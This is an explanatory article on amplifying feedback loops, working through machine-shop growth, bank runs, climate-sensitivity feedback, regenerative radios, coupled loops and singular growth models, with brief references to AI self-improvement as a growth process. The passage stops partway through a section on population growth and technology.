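# Amplifying feedback loops: how output that feeds back into input makes capacity grow

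## What an amplifying feedback loop is

An amplifying feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a change in one quantity leads to further change in that quantity in the same direction. Money in a savings account earns interest, the interest joins the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the speaker howls. This structure is also called positive feedback or reinforcing feedback. Its opposite is a balancing loop, or negative feedback, in which a change leads to effects that counteract it. For example, when a room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace, and the room warms up again.

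Economists use the idea to explain how capital builds up, epidemiologists to explain outbreaks, and climate scientists to explain why melting ice leads to more warming. It has also become central to a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now help build better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several forms this loop could take, including AI that designs better chips and AI that makes training the next model more efficient. A loop can produce explosive growth, slow growth or almost none, and the reasons are easier to see in a machine shop than in a laboratory.

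### Origins of the idea

The word "feedback" comes from early twentieth-century radio engineering, where it meant circuits that return part of an amplifier's output to its input. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) extended the study of such arrangements to "control and communication in the animal and the machine". His title comes from *kybernetes*, Greek for steersman, as Heylighen and Joslyn (2003) explain in *Cybernetics and Second Order Cybernetics*.

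Early cybernetics dealt mostly with systems that correct deviations, such as thermostats, body temperature regulation and automatic steering. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Magoroh Maruyama (1963) argued that this left out "deviation-amplifying" processes, which carry a system away from where it began. One of his examples is a rock with a small crack. Water collects in the crack, freezes and widens it, and the wider crack collects more water.

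Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. System dynamics uses stocks and flows to simulate systems made of many loops.

### Stocks, flows and a machine shop

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath or the number of people with flu. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as litres per minute or new infections per day. A causal link connects two quantities when a change in the first changes the second. A feedback loop is a chain of causal links that returns to the quantity where it started. *An Introduction to Feedback* (Martin, 1997), a teaching paper from Forrester's group, illustrates this with a cold spell. People in a chilly room put on sweaters, but this doesn't change the room's temperature, so that chain is open. The low temperature also makes the thermostat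 turn on the furnace, which heats the radiators and warms the room. This second chain starts and ends at the room's temperature, so it is a feedback loop.

For example, a shop might have 100 machine tools (lathes, milling machines and the like) that together build 10 new ones a year. The stock is the number of machines at work, and the flow is the number the shop adds to them each year. If the owner sells each year's output, the shop starts every year with the same 100 machines and builds another 10. If the owner puts the new machines to work instead, and yearly output stays at 10% of the stock, the shop builds 10 machines in the first year, 11 in the second and about 12 in the third.

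| Years elapsed | Shop that sells: machines at work | Shop that sells: total built | Shop that keeps: machines at work | Shop that keeps: total built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 259 | 159 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 673 | 573 |
| 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,745 | 1,645 |

The shop that sells is productive, and its total output rises in a straight line, but its capacity never changes. Albin and Choudhari (1996), in *Generic Structures*, another paper from Forrester's group, write the growing case as two equations:

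stock now = stock a moment ago + flow × time elapsed

flow = stock × a fixed fraction

The two equations form a loop because each uses the other's result. With a starting stock of 100 and a fraction of 10% a year, the simulated stock doubles about every seven years, so it takes as long to grow from 800 to 1,600 as from 100 to 200. This is exponential growth, one of several patterns an amplifying loop can produce.

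The growing shop meets three conditions, and its capacity would stop growing if any of them failed. First, its output can serve as input, which is less common than it sounds. A mill with 100 looms still has 100 looms however much cloth it weaves. In *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, the economist Adolph Lowe (1955) singled out machine tools because, together with labour and materials, they can make "other equipment as well as their own kind". He compared this to the way people, animals and plants multiply. The mill can sell its cloth and buy looms, which also creates a loop, but that loop depends on the market and on another firm's machine tools. Lowe concluded that the machine-tool industry is the bottleneck in any rapid industrial expansion.

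The shop also keeps the machines it makes. Machines leave the stock when they are sold or wear out. If 10 of the 100 machines wore out each year, the 10 new ones would only replace them, and the shop would not grow. In Lowe's model of a stationary economy, machines make machines, but all of the new equipment replaces old equipment.

In an amplifying feedback loop, the retained machines must also raise the rate of production. Suppose the owner keeps every new machine but can't find anyone to operate them. The shop still builds 10 machines a year, so its stock grows by 10 a year, but the added machines don't contribute to further growth.

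### Growth that needs no loop

Two quantities can rise together, and even supply each other, without forming a loop. Maruyama gives the example of two imaginary firms. Eisen Iron sells iron to Dexter Tool, and Dexter sells tools to Eisen. But Dexter can make up any shortfall in iron from other suppliers, and Eisen is only one of Dexter's many customers, so neither firm's output depends on the other's. Then a shipbuilding industry grows up nearby, demand for iron and tools jumps, and both firms expand. An observer who knew of their trade might infer that each firm was driving the other's growth, when the shipyards were driving both. For Maruyama, mutual causation exists only if a change in one firm's output alters the other's and the effect then returns to the first. Similarly, if the machine shop's owner buys 10 machines every year out of an inheritance, the shop's capacity rises without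 a loop, because it would rise by the same amount if the shop built nothing.

A single improvement is part of an amplifying feedback loop only if it helps bring about the next improvement. Lowe, following the economist Roy Harrod, distinguishes a "once-over" change, such as introducing one new technique, from continuous change. If a better cutting tool lets the shop that sells its machines build 12 a year instead of 10, the line of total output becomes steeper once and then stays straight.

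Repetition alone doesn't make a loop amplifying either. The shop that sells its output repeats the same year indefinitely, starting each one with the same capacity. In a real shop, the workers would probably learn from building so many machines. Their skill would then be a stock too, and one would have to ask whether greater skill speeds up further learning.

Teachers who train teachers are a harder case. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives them as an example of feedback that fades, since teachers learn from other teachers without causing runaway improvement in education. It attributes this to a ceiling, because human intelligence limits how good a teacher can become. But there may be little growth for a ceiling to limit, depending on which stock is meant.

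If the stock is the number of teachers, all three conditions can hold. One teacher trains several others, they stay in the profession, and some of them train more. A country with few teachers can build a large teaching force this way, until it runs short of recruits or money for salaries. If the stock is the average teacher's skill, the conditions seem much less likely to hold. A trainee who learns everything the instructor knows only matches the instructor, so training copies skill without adding to it, and retirement constantly removes skill that training has to replace. Skill would amplify itself only if better teachers regularly trained teachers who surpassed them, by enough to outpace those losses. Better methods do accumulate in books and curricula, but they add to the stock of written knowledge, whose effect on the next round of discoveries is a separate question.

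### The sign of a loop

A causal link can pass on a change in the same direction (more machines, more output) or in the opposite direction (more sanitation, fewer bacteria). A loop is amplifying if it has an even number of opposing links, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number, because each opposing link reverses the change and a second one reverses it back. Penn State's course page *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* treats this as multiplication, with +1 for a link in the same direction and −1 for an opposing one. More polar ice makes the Earth more reflective (+1), a more reflective Earth absorbs less sunlight (−1), more absorbed sunlight means higher temperatures (+1), and higher temperatures mean less ice (−1). The product is +1, so the loop amplifies any change that enters it, whether warming or cooling.

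Maruyama applied the rule to a city with several loops at once. More people produce more garbage, garbage breeds bacteria, bacteria cause disease, and disease reduces the number of people. This loop has one opposing link, so it limits the population. A larger population also brings modernisation, which brings sanitation. Sanitation reduces bacteria and therefore disease, so the population grows further. This second loop has two opposing links, so it is amplifying.

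Whether this city grows depends on the strength of each loop as well as its sign. Loop gain measures that strength as the size of a change after one trip round the loop divided by its size before. A loop can have the right sign and still have very little effect. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a manufacturer with production costs of $10 million a year who spends $5 million on research and makes the process 3% more efficient. The saving is $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The loop is amplifying by the sign rule, because profit pays for research and research raises profit, but explosive growth would take a long time.

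### Loops that run downwards

The "positive" in positive feedback refers to the sign of the loop. Martin warns beginners that it does not mean "good", and it does not mean growth either. The Systems Thinker's *Anatomy of a Reinforcing Loop* describes a company whose layoffs lower the confidence of the remaining employees. Their productivity falls, the company's return on investment falls with it, and managers respond with more layoffs. Two of the four links are opposing. Relabeling the variable "hires" instead of "layoffs" changes the sign of both links that touch it, so the number of opposing links stays even and the loop still amplifies.

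Debt grows by the same arithmetic as savings. In Albin and Choudhari's model, a bank balance that starts below zero moves further below zero. A loan of $1,000 at 10% interest, with no repayments, becomes a debt of about $4,000 after 14 years.

In an amplifying decline, each loss helps to cause the next one, but not every decline works this way. If a tenth of the shop's machines wore out each year and the owner replaced none, the shop would lose 10 machines, then 9, then about 8. The losses shrink as the stock shrinks, so this is a balancing loop. Martin classes radioactive decay as negative feedback for the same reason.

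A bank run is the standard example. A bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Withdrawals reduce its cash, a shortage of cash reduces the remaining depositors' confidence, and lower confidence brings more withdrawals. Two of these links are opposing, the one from withdrawals to cash and the one from confidence to withdrawals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes how a rumour of withdrawals too large for the bank to meet can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton coined that term in 1948 for a false belief that comes true because people act on it, and that he illustrated it with an invented bank.

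Real runs can be very fast. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of Silicon Valley Bank, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. The run was only partly a case of Merton's prophecy, because it amplified a weakness that was already there. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on the bank's management, which had neglected basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and also noted the bank's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

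A bank run in Brooklyn in August 1929 had a much smaller trigger. *Brooklyn Savings Bank (New York, NY)*, an entry in a database of historical bank runs, traces the withdrawals to a false rumour that the bank's president had died. He actually had boils on his neck. The bank borrowed from its reserve, hired extra tellers and paid depositors who came to the counter. Withdrawals no longer led to a visible shortage of cash, and the run ended.

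## When feedback settles and when it runs away

A microphone in a lecture hall always picks up some sound from the loudspeakers, but most lectures pass without a howl. The loop gain determines whether a howl starts. If a sound returns at half its original strength, the loop gain is 0.5 and the echoes fade, but if it returns even slightly stronger than it left, each trip makes it louder.

The machine shop that keeps its output has a loop gain of 1.1 a year, because an extra machine is still there a year later and has built a tenth of another.

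### The threshold at one

Many loops also receive a steady push from outside. Suppose a singer holds one note in front of the microphone. On each cycle the loudspeaker plays the singer's note, with strength s, plus whatever returns from the previous cycle. If A(n) is the total strength after n cycles and g is the loop gain, then

A(n+1) = s + gA(n)

Starting from silence, the total is s after one cycle, s + gs after two and s + gs + g²s after three. Each new term is g times the one before it. To add up n of these terms, multiply the whole sum by g and subtract the result from the original sum. Everything cancels except the first term of one and the last term of the other, which leaves

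A(n) = s(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

If g is between 0 and 1, gⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total settles at s/(1 − g). If g is 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the sum is n copies of s, so the total grows linearly. If g is above 1, gⁿ grows exponentially and so does the total. The table shows the results for a push of 1 per cycle.

| Loop gain | After 10 cycles | After 50 cycles | In the long run |
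|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.95 | settles at 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | settles at 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows in a straight line |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64.5 | grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | grows exponentially |

Amplifying feedback therefore doesn't have to run away. At a gain of 0.9, the singer's note grows tenfold and then holds steady, and it dies out if the singer stops. Above a gain of 1, the sound keeps growing even without the singer. An epidemic also spreads only above this threshold, and the operators of a nuclear reactor keep its chain reaction close to it.

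Near the threshold, a small error in the gain g changes the final total greatly. If g is 0.5, give or take 0.05, the total lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If g is 0.9, give or take 0.05, the total lies between 6.7 and 20. If g is 0.97 with the same error, the range extends past the threshold, so the total might settle as low as 12.5 or never settle.

Early observations may not help much either. After 10 cycles, gains of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 produce totals within about 10% of one another, although the loop with a gain of 0.99 will settle and the one with a gain of 1.01 will grow exponentially.

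### Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide

Climate scientists have estimated both the outside push and the feedback for the Earth's temperature, so the formula can be checked against a real system. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds an estimated 3.93 watts of heat per square metre, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, about 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, the Earth would warm by about 1.2 °C (3.93 divided by 3.22) before the extra radiation balanced the extra heat.

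But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Ice and snow melt, so the Earth reflects less sunlight. Clouds also change, which on balance adds to the warming. With these feedbacks included, Forster and colleagues' best estimate is 3 °C per doubling.

The feedback fraction f is the loop gain of all these processes together. Putting the two temperatures into the formula gives

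3 = 1.2/(1 − f)

so 1 − f is 0.4 and f is 0.6. The first 1.2 °C leads to another 0.72 °C, which leads to another 0.43 °C, and so on, and the sum approaches 3 °C. The separate rounds are only a way of doing the accounts, since in the real climate the feedbacks all operate at once.

One can also calculate f by adding up its parts. According to Forster and colleagues, water vapour, together with a related change in how temperature falls with height, adds 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Each added watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.31 °C (1 divided by 3.22). Multiplying the two gives a feedback fraction of 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.11 for ice and snow and 0.13 for clouds, for a total of 0.64.

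A fraction of 0.64 implies 3.4 °C of warming, which matches the middle estimate that Forster and colleagues reach from physical processes alone. Their overall estimate of 3 °C also draws on temperature records and ancient climates. Raising the fraction by just 0.04, from 0.60 to 0.64, adds 0.4 °C of warming.

Forster and colleagues put the climate's net feedback at −1.16 watts per square metre per degree. The figure is negative, even though the loops just described are amplifying, because it also includes the extra radiation to space, a balancing loop stronger than all the amplifying loops combined. At f = 1, the amplifying loops would exactly cancel this balancing loop.

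### Why the uncertainty leans upwards

A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2.4 °C if f were 0.5 instead of 0.6, and by 4.0 °C if it were 0.7. The same error of 0.1 in f lowers the warming by 0.6 °C in one direction and raises it by 1.0 °C in the other.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, argued that this explains the long upper tail in estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They illustrated it with a bell curve for f, centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate model studies. The centre of the curve corresponds to 3.4 °C of warming. One standard deviation below and above the centre correspond to 2.5 °C and 5.5 °C, and two standard deviations correspond to 2.0 °C and 13 °C.

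Roe and Baker also claimed that understanding the physical processes better would do little to narrow the range. They based this largely on their finding that reducing the uncertainty in f hardly changed the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted that the formula magnifies uncertainty but rejected the pessimistic conclusion. They repeated the calculation and found that the probability of warming falling in a fixed interval stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 as the standard deviation of f rose from 0.10 to 0.20. But that probability is a poor measure of spread. It is zero when f is known exactly, rises as f becomes more uncertain, levels off, and falls again when the possible values scatter beyond the interval. Roe and Baker had looked at the range where it levels off. When f is near 0.65,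 the standard deviation of warming is about 9.8 times that of f, so halving the spread in f roughly halves the spread in warming.

Hannart and colleagues seem to be right about this, because a formula that magnifies errors in f also magnifies the benefit of correcting them. Later assessments partly support them. Forster and colleagues report that research since the previous assessment has cut the uncertainty in the cloud feedback by about half. Their likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 to 4 °C, compared with 2 to 4.5 °C in the IPCC's 2007 report. However, some of that narrowing comes from combining several kinds of evidence. Their very likely range based on physical processes alone is still 2.1 to 7.7 °C, and they explain its long upper tail as Roe and Baker do.

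Another objection concerns the formula itself. It assumes that f stays the same however much the Earth warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, pointed out that the infinite warming at f = 1 is a product of this assumption. The formula keeps the part of the heat balance that is proportional to the temperature change and drops the parts that depend on its square and higher powers. As f approaches 1, the proportional part shrinks to nothing, so the dropped parts determine the outcome. When Zaliapin and Ghil kept the squared term, the warming at f = 1 became

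ΔT = √(ΔR/a)

where ΔR is the added heat and a measures how strongly the heat balance bends as the temperature changes. For any positive a, this is a finite number.

In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) replied that the algebra was correct but made little difference at realistic values. In the published climate models they examined, a lay between about −0.06 and 0.06. It would have to be almost ten times larger to remove much of the skew, and in several models it was negative, which makes the upper tail longer. In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) answered that these estimates left out part of a. They added that the skew also depends on assuming a broad, symmetrical error in f, for which Roe and Baker had given no physical reason.

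The two sides were largely talking about different parts of the curve. If a is 0.06 and the added heat is 4 watts per square metre, Zaliapin and Ghil's equation gives about 8 °C of warming at f = 1, which is finite but more than twice the best estimate. The simple formula is a reasonable guide when f is around 0.6, but near 1 it shows only that the response will be large, and other processes determine how large.

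Those processes can also stop a runaway change at a new stable state. Zaliapin and Ghil describe a simple climate model with two stable states, today's climate and a frozen "snowball Earth". An unstable balance point lies between them, about 10 °C below the present temperature. If the model planet cools past that point, growing ice cover cools it further until it settles in the frozen state. Roe and Baker doubted that such jumps are a practical concern for the global climate in plausible futures.

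### A radio on both sides of the threshold

Edwin Armstrong's regenerative receiver shows the threshold in a device with adjustable loop gain. Armstrong devised the circuit in 1912, as an engineering student at Columbia University, and patented it in 1914. A single vacuum tube of that period amplified only weakly, so Armstrong fed part of its output back to its input through a second coil, placed next to the tuning coil. The tube then amplified the same signal again and again. In many sets the listener changed the loop gain by hand, moving the two coils closer together or farther apart.

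With a loop gain of 0.9, the signal comes out 10 times stronger than it would without feedback, and with 0.98 it comes out 50 times stronger. Feedback also helps to separate stations, because a tuned circuit responds best to one frequency and the loop gain is highest there. If the gain is 0.98 at the wanted station's frequency and 0.8 at its neighbour's, the feedback multiplies the wanted signal by 50 and the other by only 5.

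The best reception was just below the threshold, which made the receiver hard to handle. If the gain drifts from 0.98 to 0.99, the signal doubles in strength, and another 0.01 brings the gain to the threshold. Above that, the circuit oscillates, which means it produces a steady radio wave of its own. It needs no signal from a station, because the faint electrical noise in any circuit is enough to start the wave. The listener heard a squeal, and so did the neighbours, because some of the wave escaped through the aerial. Radio engineers also used the effect deliberately in transmitters, which need a source of steady waves.

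Even then the wave eventually leveled off. A tube can carry only a limited current, so the loop gain falls as the wave gets stronger, and growth stops when the gain reaches 1.

### How gains combine

The gain of a single loop is the product of the strengths of its links. This is why the water vapour calculation multiplied 1.30 watts per degree by 0.31 degrees per watt. A loop with four links of 0.9 has a gain of only 0.66, and if any link is zero, the gain is zero however strong the others are.

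When several loops pass through the same quantity, their gains add, as the fractions for water vapour, ice and clouds did, but their effects on the total do not simply add. Frierson (2024), in *Feedback*, a chapter of a climate textbook, gives the example of one feedback with a fraction of 0.4, which causes 67% more warming than there would be without it. Two such feedbacks make the warming five times as large as it would be with neither, and a third with half the strength of either brings the system to the threshold. In the IPCC figures, the warming that each of the three groups of climate feedbacks would add alone sums to about 1.1 °C. Together they add about 2.1 °C, because each also amplifies the warming that the others cause.

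Coupled loops run through different quantities but affect one another. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have a microphone and a loudspeaker, and each system has a loop gain of 0.6. With the door closed, a handclap of strength 100 in either room fades to 60, then 36, then 22. Now someone opens the door, and half of the sound in each room also returns through the other room's loudspeaker. If A and B are the strengths of the sound in the two rooms, then

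next A = 0.6A + 0.5B

next B = 0.5A + 0.6B

| Cycle | Room A, door closed | Room A, door open | Room B, door open | Both rooms, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 61 | 60 | 121 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 129.7 | 129.7 | 259.4 |

Sound would die out in either loop alone, but with the two loops combined it grows by 10% a cycle. Each unit of sound in one room produces 0.6 units in that room and 0.5 units next door, for a total of 1.1.

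If the rooms had different gains, one could not simply add the numbers like this. The general rule is to arrange all the gains in a grid, or matrix, and find its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a pattern grows or shrinks each cycle while keeping its proportions. Equal sound in both rooms is one such pattern, and it grows by a factor of 1.1. A difference between the rooms is another, and it shrinks by a factor of 0.1, which is why the two columns in the table become almost equal so quickly. For two loops with gains a and d, coupled with strengths b and c, the largest eigenvalue is

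(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc))/2

The combined system runs away if this number is above 1. In the example it is (1.2 + √1)/2, or 1.1.

The two couplings appear in the formula only as the product bc, so they raise the largest eigenvalue only if sound travels both ways, which adds a loop from one room to the other and back. If room A's sound reached room B but none came back, the product would be zero, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.6, and a handclap would still die out. If half of the sound went one way and a fifth came back, the eigenvalue would be about 0.92, still below the threshold.

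A technician who tested each room with the other system switched off would measure 0.6 both times and wrongly expect both rooms to stay quiet. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) applies the eigenvalue rule to groups of research organisations, including AI laboratories that learn from one another, and similarly finds that a group can be above the threshold even when every member is below it.

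A threshold of 1 has a different meaning in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also multiplies strengths along loops and adds them across loops, but its strengths are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the *speed* of improvement when the level already reached rises by one per cent. If the total is below 1, improvement continues at a falling percentage rate, whereas the sound in the lecture hall eventually stops growing when its gain is below 1. If the total is above 1, the percentage rate rises.

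## Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

The elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1 appears as an exponent in the standard equation for growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level reached so far, such as the number of machines in a shop, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the scale. The growth exponent r measures how strongly the speed depends on the level, so if A rises by 1%, the speed rises by about r%.

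In the machine shop, r is 1 if twice as many machines build twice as many new ones a year. In the shop that has no operators for its new machines, r is 0. If crowding means that doubling the number of machines raises output by only 41%, r is 0.5. If a bigger shop can specialise, so that twice as many machines build 2.8 times as many new ones, r is 1.5.

### Solving the equation

When r is 0, the speed is always k, so A rises in a straight line:

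A = A₀ + kt

A₀ is the level at the start and t is the time elapsed. When r is 1, the speed is a fixed fraction of the level, so the percentage growth rate never changes and A grows exponentially:

A = A₀e^(kt)

Here e is about 2.718. With k at 0.1 a year, 100 machines become 272 after ten years. The shop described earlier had 259 by then, because it added new machines once a year, whereas the equation assumes continuous growth.

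For any other r, it helps to follow A^(1−r) instead of A. By the chain rule of calculus, its rate of change is

(1 − r)A^(−r) × dA/dt

Replacing dA/dt with kA^r makes the powers of A cancel, which leaves (1 − r)k. This is a constant, so A^(1−r) moves in a straight line even though A does not:

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. If r is 0.5, the equation becomes √A = 1 + 0.05t. Squaring both sides gives a curve that rises faster than a straight line but more slowly than an exponential. If r is 1.5, the equation becomes 1/√A = 1 − 0.05t. The right-hand side falls to zero at year 20, which means A becomes infinite at that point.

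| Years elapsed | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The four results are within 1% of one another after one year, but after 19 years the largest is more than 100 times the smallest. When r is 1.5, nearly all the growth comes at the end. A is 4 at the halfway point, 400 one year before the end and 40,000 five weeks before the end.

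Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does here, is called singular growth. In this equation it happens whenever r is above 1, at the time

t* = A₀^(1−r)/((r − 1)k)

The date at which the number of machines becomes infinite is sensitive to r. In the example, it is year 100 if r is 1.1, year 20 if r is 1.5, and year 10 if r is 2. No machine shop can contain infinitely many machines, so the equation must stop describing the shop before that date. It may still describe earlier growth well, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of bacteria in a dish that will eventually fill up.

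### Growing and speeding up

Dividing the speed of growth by the level gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. In the example, all four quantities start out growing at 10% a year. By year 19 the rate is 3.4% for r = 0, 5.1% for r = 0.5, still 10% for r = 1, and 200% for r = 1.5.

Both r and loop gain have a threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse. Loop gain determines whether a quantity grows from its own feedback, while r determines whether its *percentage* growth rate rises. A loop can be well above one threshold and below the other.

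To compare them, take one year as a trip round the loop and add a small extra amount to A at the start of the year. In the straight-line solution, the extra amount opens a gap in A^(1−r), and that gap never changes, because both lines have the same slope. Converted back into A, the gap grows over the year by a factor that is the loop gain:

(level at the end of the year/level at the start)^r

If r is 0, the loop gain is always 1, because an extra machine stays in the shop but builds nothing. If r is 0.5, the loop gain is 1.05 in the first year and 1.03 in the eleventh, and it keeps approaching 1 without falling below it. If r is 1, the loop gain is about 1.11 every year. If r is 1.5, it is 1.17 in the first year, 1.37 in the eleventh and 8 in the nineteenth.

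The loop gain is therefore above 1 whenever the growth exponent r is above 0, provided that nothing drains away what the loop produces. Evidence that a process reinforces itself shows only that r is above 0. Whether r is above or below 1 determines how the gain changes over time. A savings account at a fixed interest rate has a loop gain above 1 and an r of exactly 1, so it grows forever at a constant percentage rate.

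The threshold at r = 1 is nevertheless a loop-gain threshold in disguise. Let x be the natural logarithm of A, written ln A. Equal steps in x are equal percentage changes in A, and x rises at the percentage growth rate:

dx/dt = ke^((r−1)x)

If one quantity has a small lead over another in x, the lead changes at the rate

(r − 1)ke^((r−1)x) × lead

Everything in this expression apart from (r − 1) is positive, so the percentage lead grows if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1 and shrinks if r is below 1. An absolute lead, by contrast, stays the same when the loop gain is 1.

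For example, if one quantity starts at 1 and another at 1.01, the second has a lead of 1%. After ten years the lead is 0.5% if r is 0, 0.7% if r is 0.5, still 1% if r is 1, and 2% if r is 1.5. The absolute lead grows in every case except r = 0.

### When growth becomes infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential is singular. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation and doesn't hold for growth in general. He replaces kA^r with any function of the level:

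dA/dt = f(A)

At speed f(A), climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite at time t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise never does, however fast it grows. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because growth would stop if it reached zero.

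His counterexample is f(A) = A ln A. The percentage growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit as A rises, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A ln A) is infinite. The time each doubling takes shows why. In the table, A starts at 2 and each function is multiplied by 0.1 a year.

| Doubling | Years if f = 0.1A | Years if f = 0.1A ln A | Years if f = 0.1A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
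| 2 to 4 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 to 8 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 to 16 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 14.1 |

When A grows at a rate proportional to A^1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, like the fading echoes in the lecture hall. When the rate is proportional to A ln A, the doublings also get shorter, but the tenth takes about one year and the hundredth about a tenth of a year. Their total grows slowly but has no upper limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

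If dA/dt is 0.1A ln A, then x = ln A obeys dx/dt = 0.1x, which is ordinary exponential growth. So ln A doubles every 6.9 years, and A squares itself in the same time. Starting from 2, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after 69 years it has more than 300 digits, though it remains finite at every date.

The zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this setting. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in A(ln A)^1.01, makes growth singular. Economists who work with kA^r sometimes dismiss exponential growth as a "knife-edge" case because r would have to be exactly 1, and A ln A might seem even less likely. Ord replies that this objection assumes the formula must be a power of A. He suggests that A ln A could arise if A is a number of researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another.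 He concedes that small effects, such as duplicated work, could easily push the process out of the zone. The zone becomes much wider once one allows for the time each cycle of the loop takes.

Rising percentage growth rates are thus poor evidence that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A then grows by a factor of about 1,300 in the first year and about three trillion in two, but it remains finite at every date. To show that growth is singular, one would have to know how f behaves at levels far above any observed so far.

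### World population and the year 2026

The best-known singular curve fitted to real data describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The three electrical engineers proposed that a larger human population might grow at a higher percentage rate, because people can communicate and join forces against nature. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth, so that it levels off in the S-shape of the logistic curve.

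They fitted the formula

N = 179 billion/τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until a fixed date. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with an error of 5.5 years either way. Since the power is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the years left, and it doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone by. This corresponds to a growth exponent of about 2. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was only 7%.

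Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the formula, applied to the population figures of the time, would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that the prediction in 1960 required extrapolating only 4% beyond the last data point.

That figure is based on calendar years. Measured in population doublings, the data covered four or five, from between 100 and 200 million people to almost 3 billion, while the extrapolation covered infinitely many. The formula also fails when extended into the past, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

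### Why population growth sped up

The fit by itself doesn't explain why more people should mean faster growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic explanation based on two links. The link from people to technology is that each person has some chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it. With g as the research productivity of one person, technology A therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population p:

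(dA/dt)/A = gp

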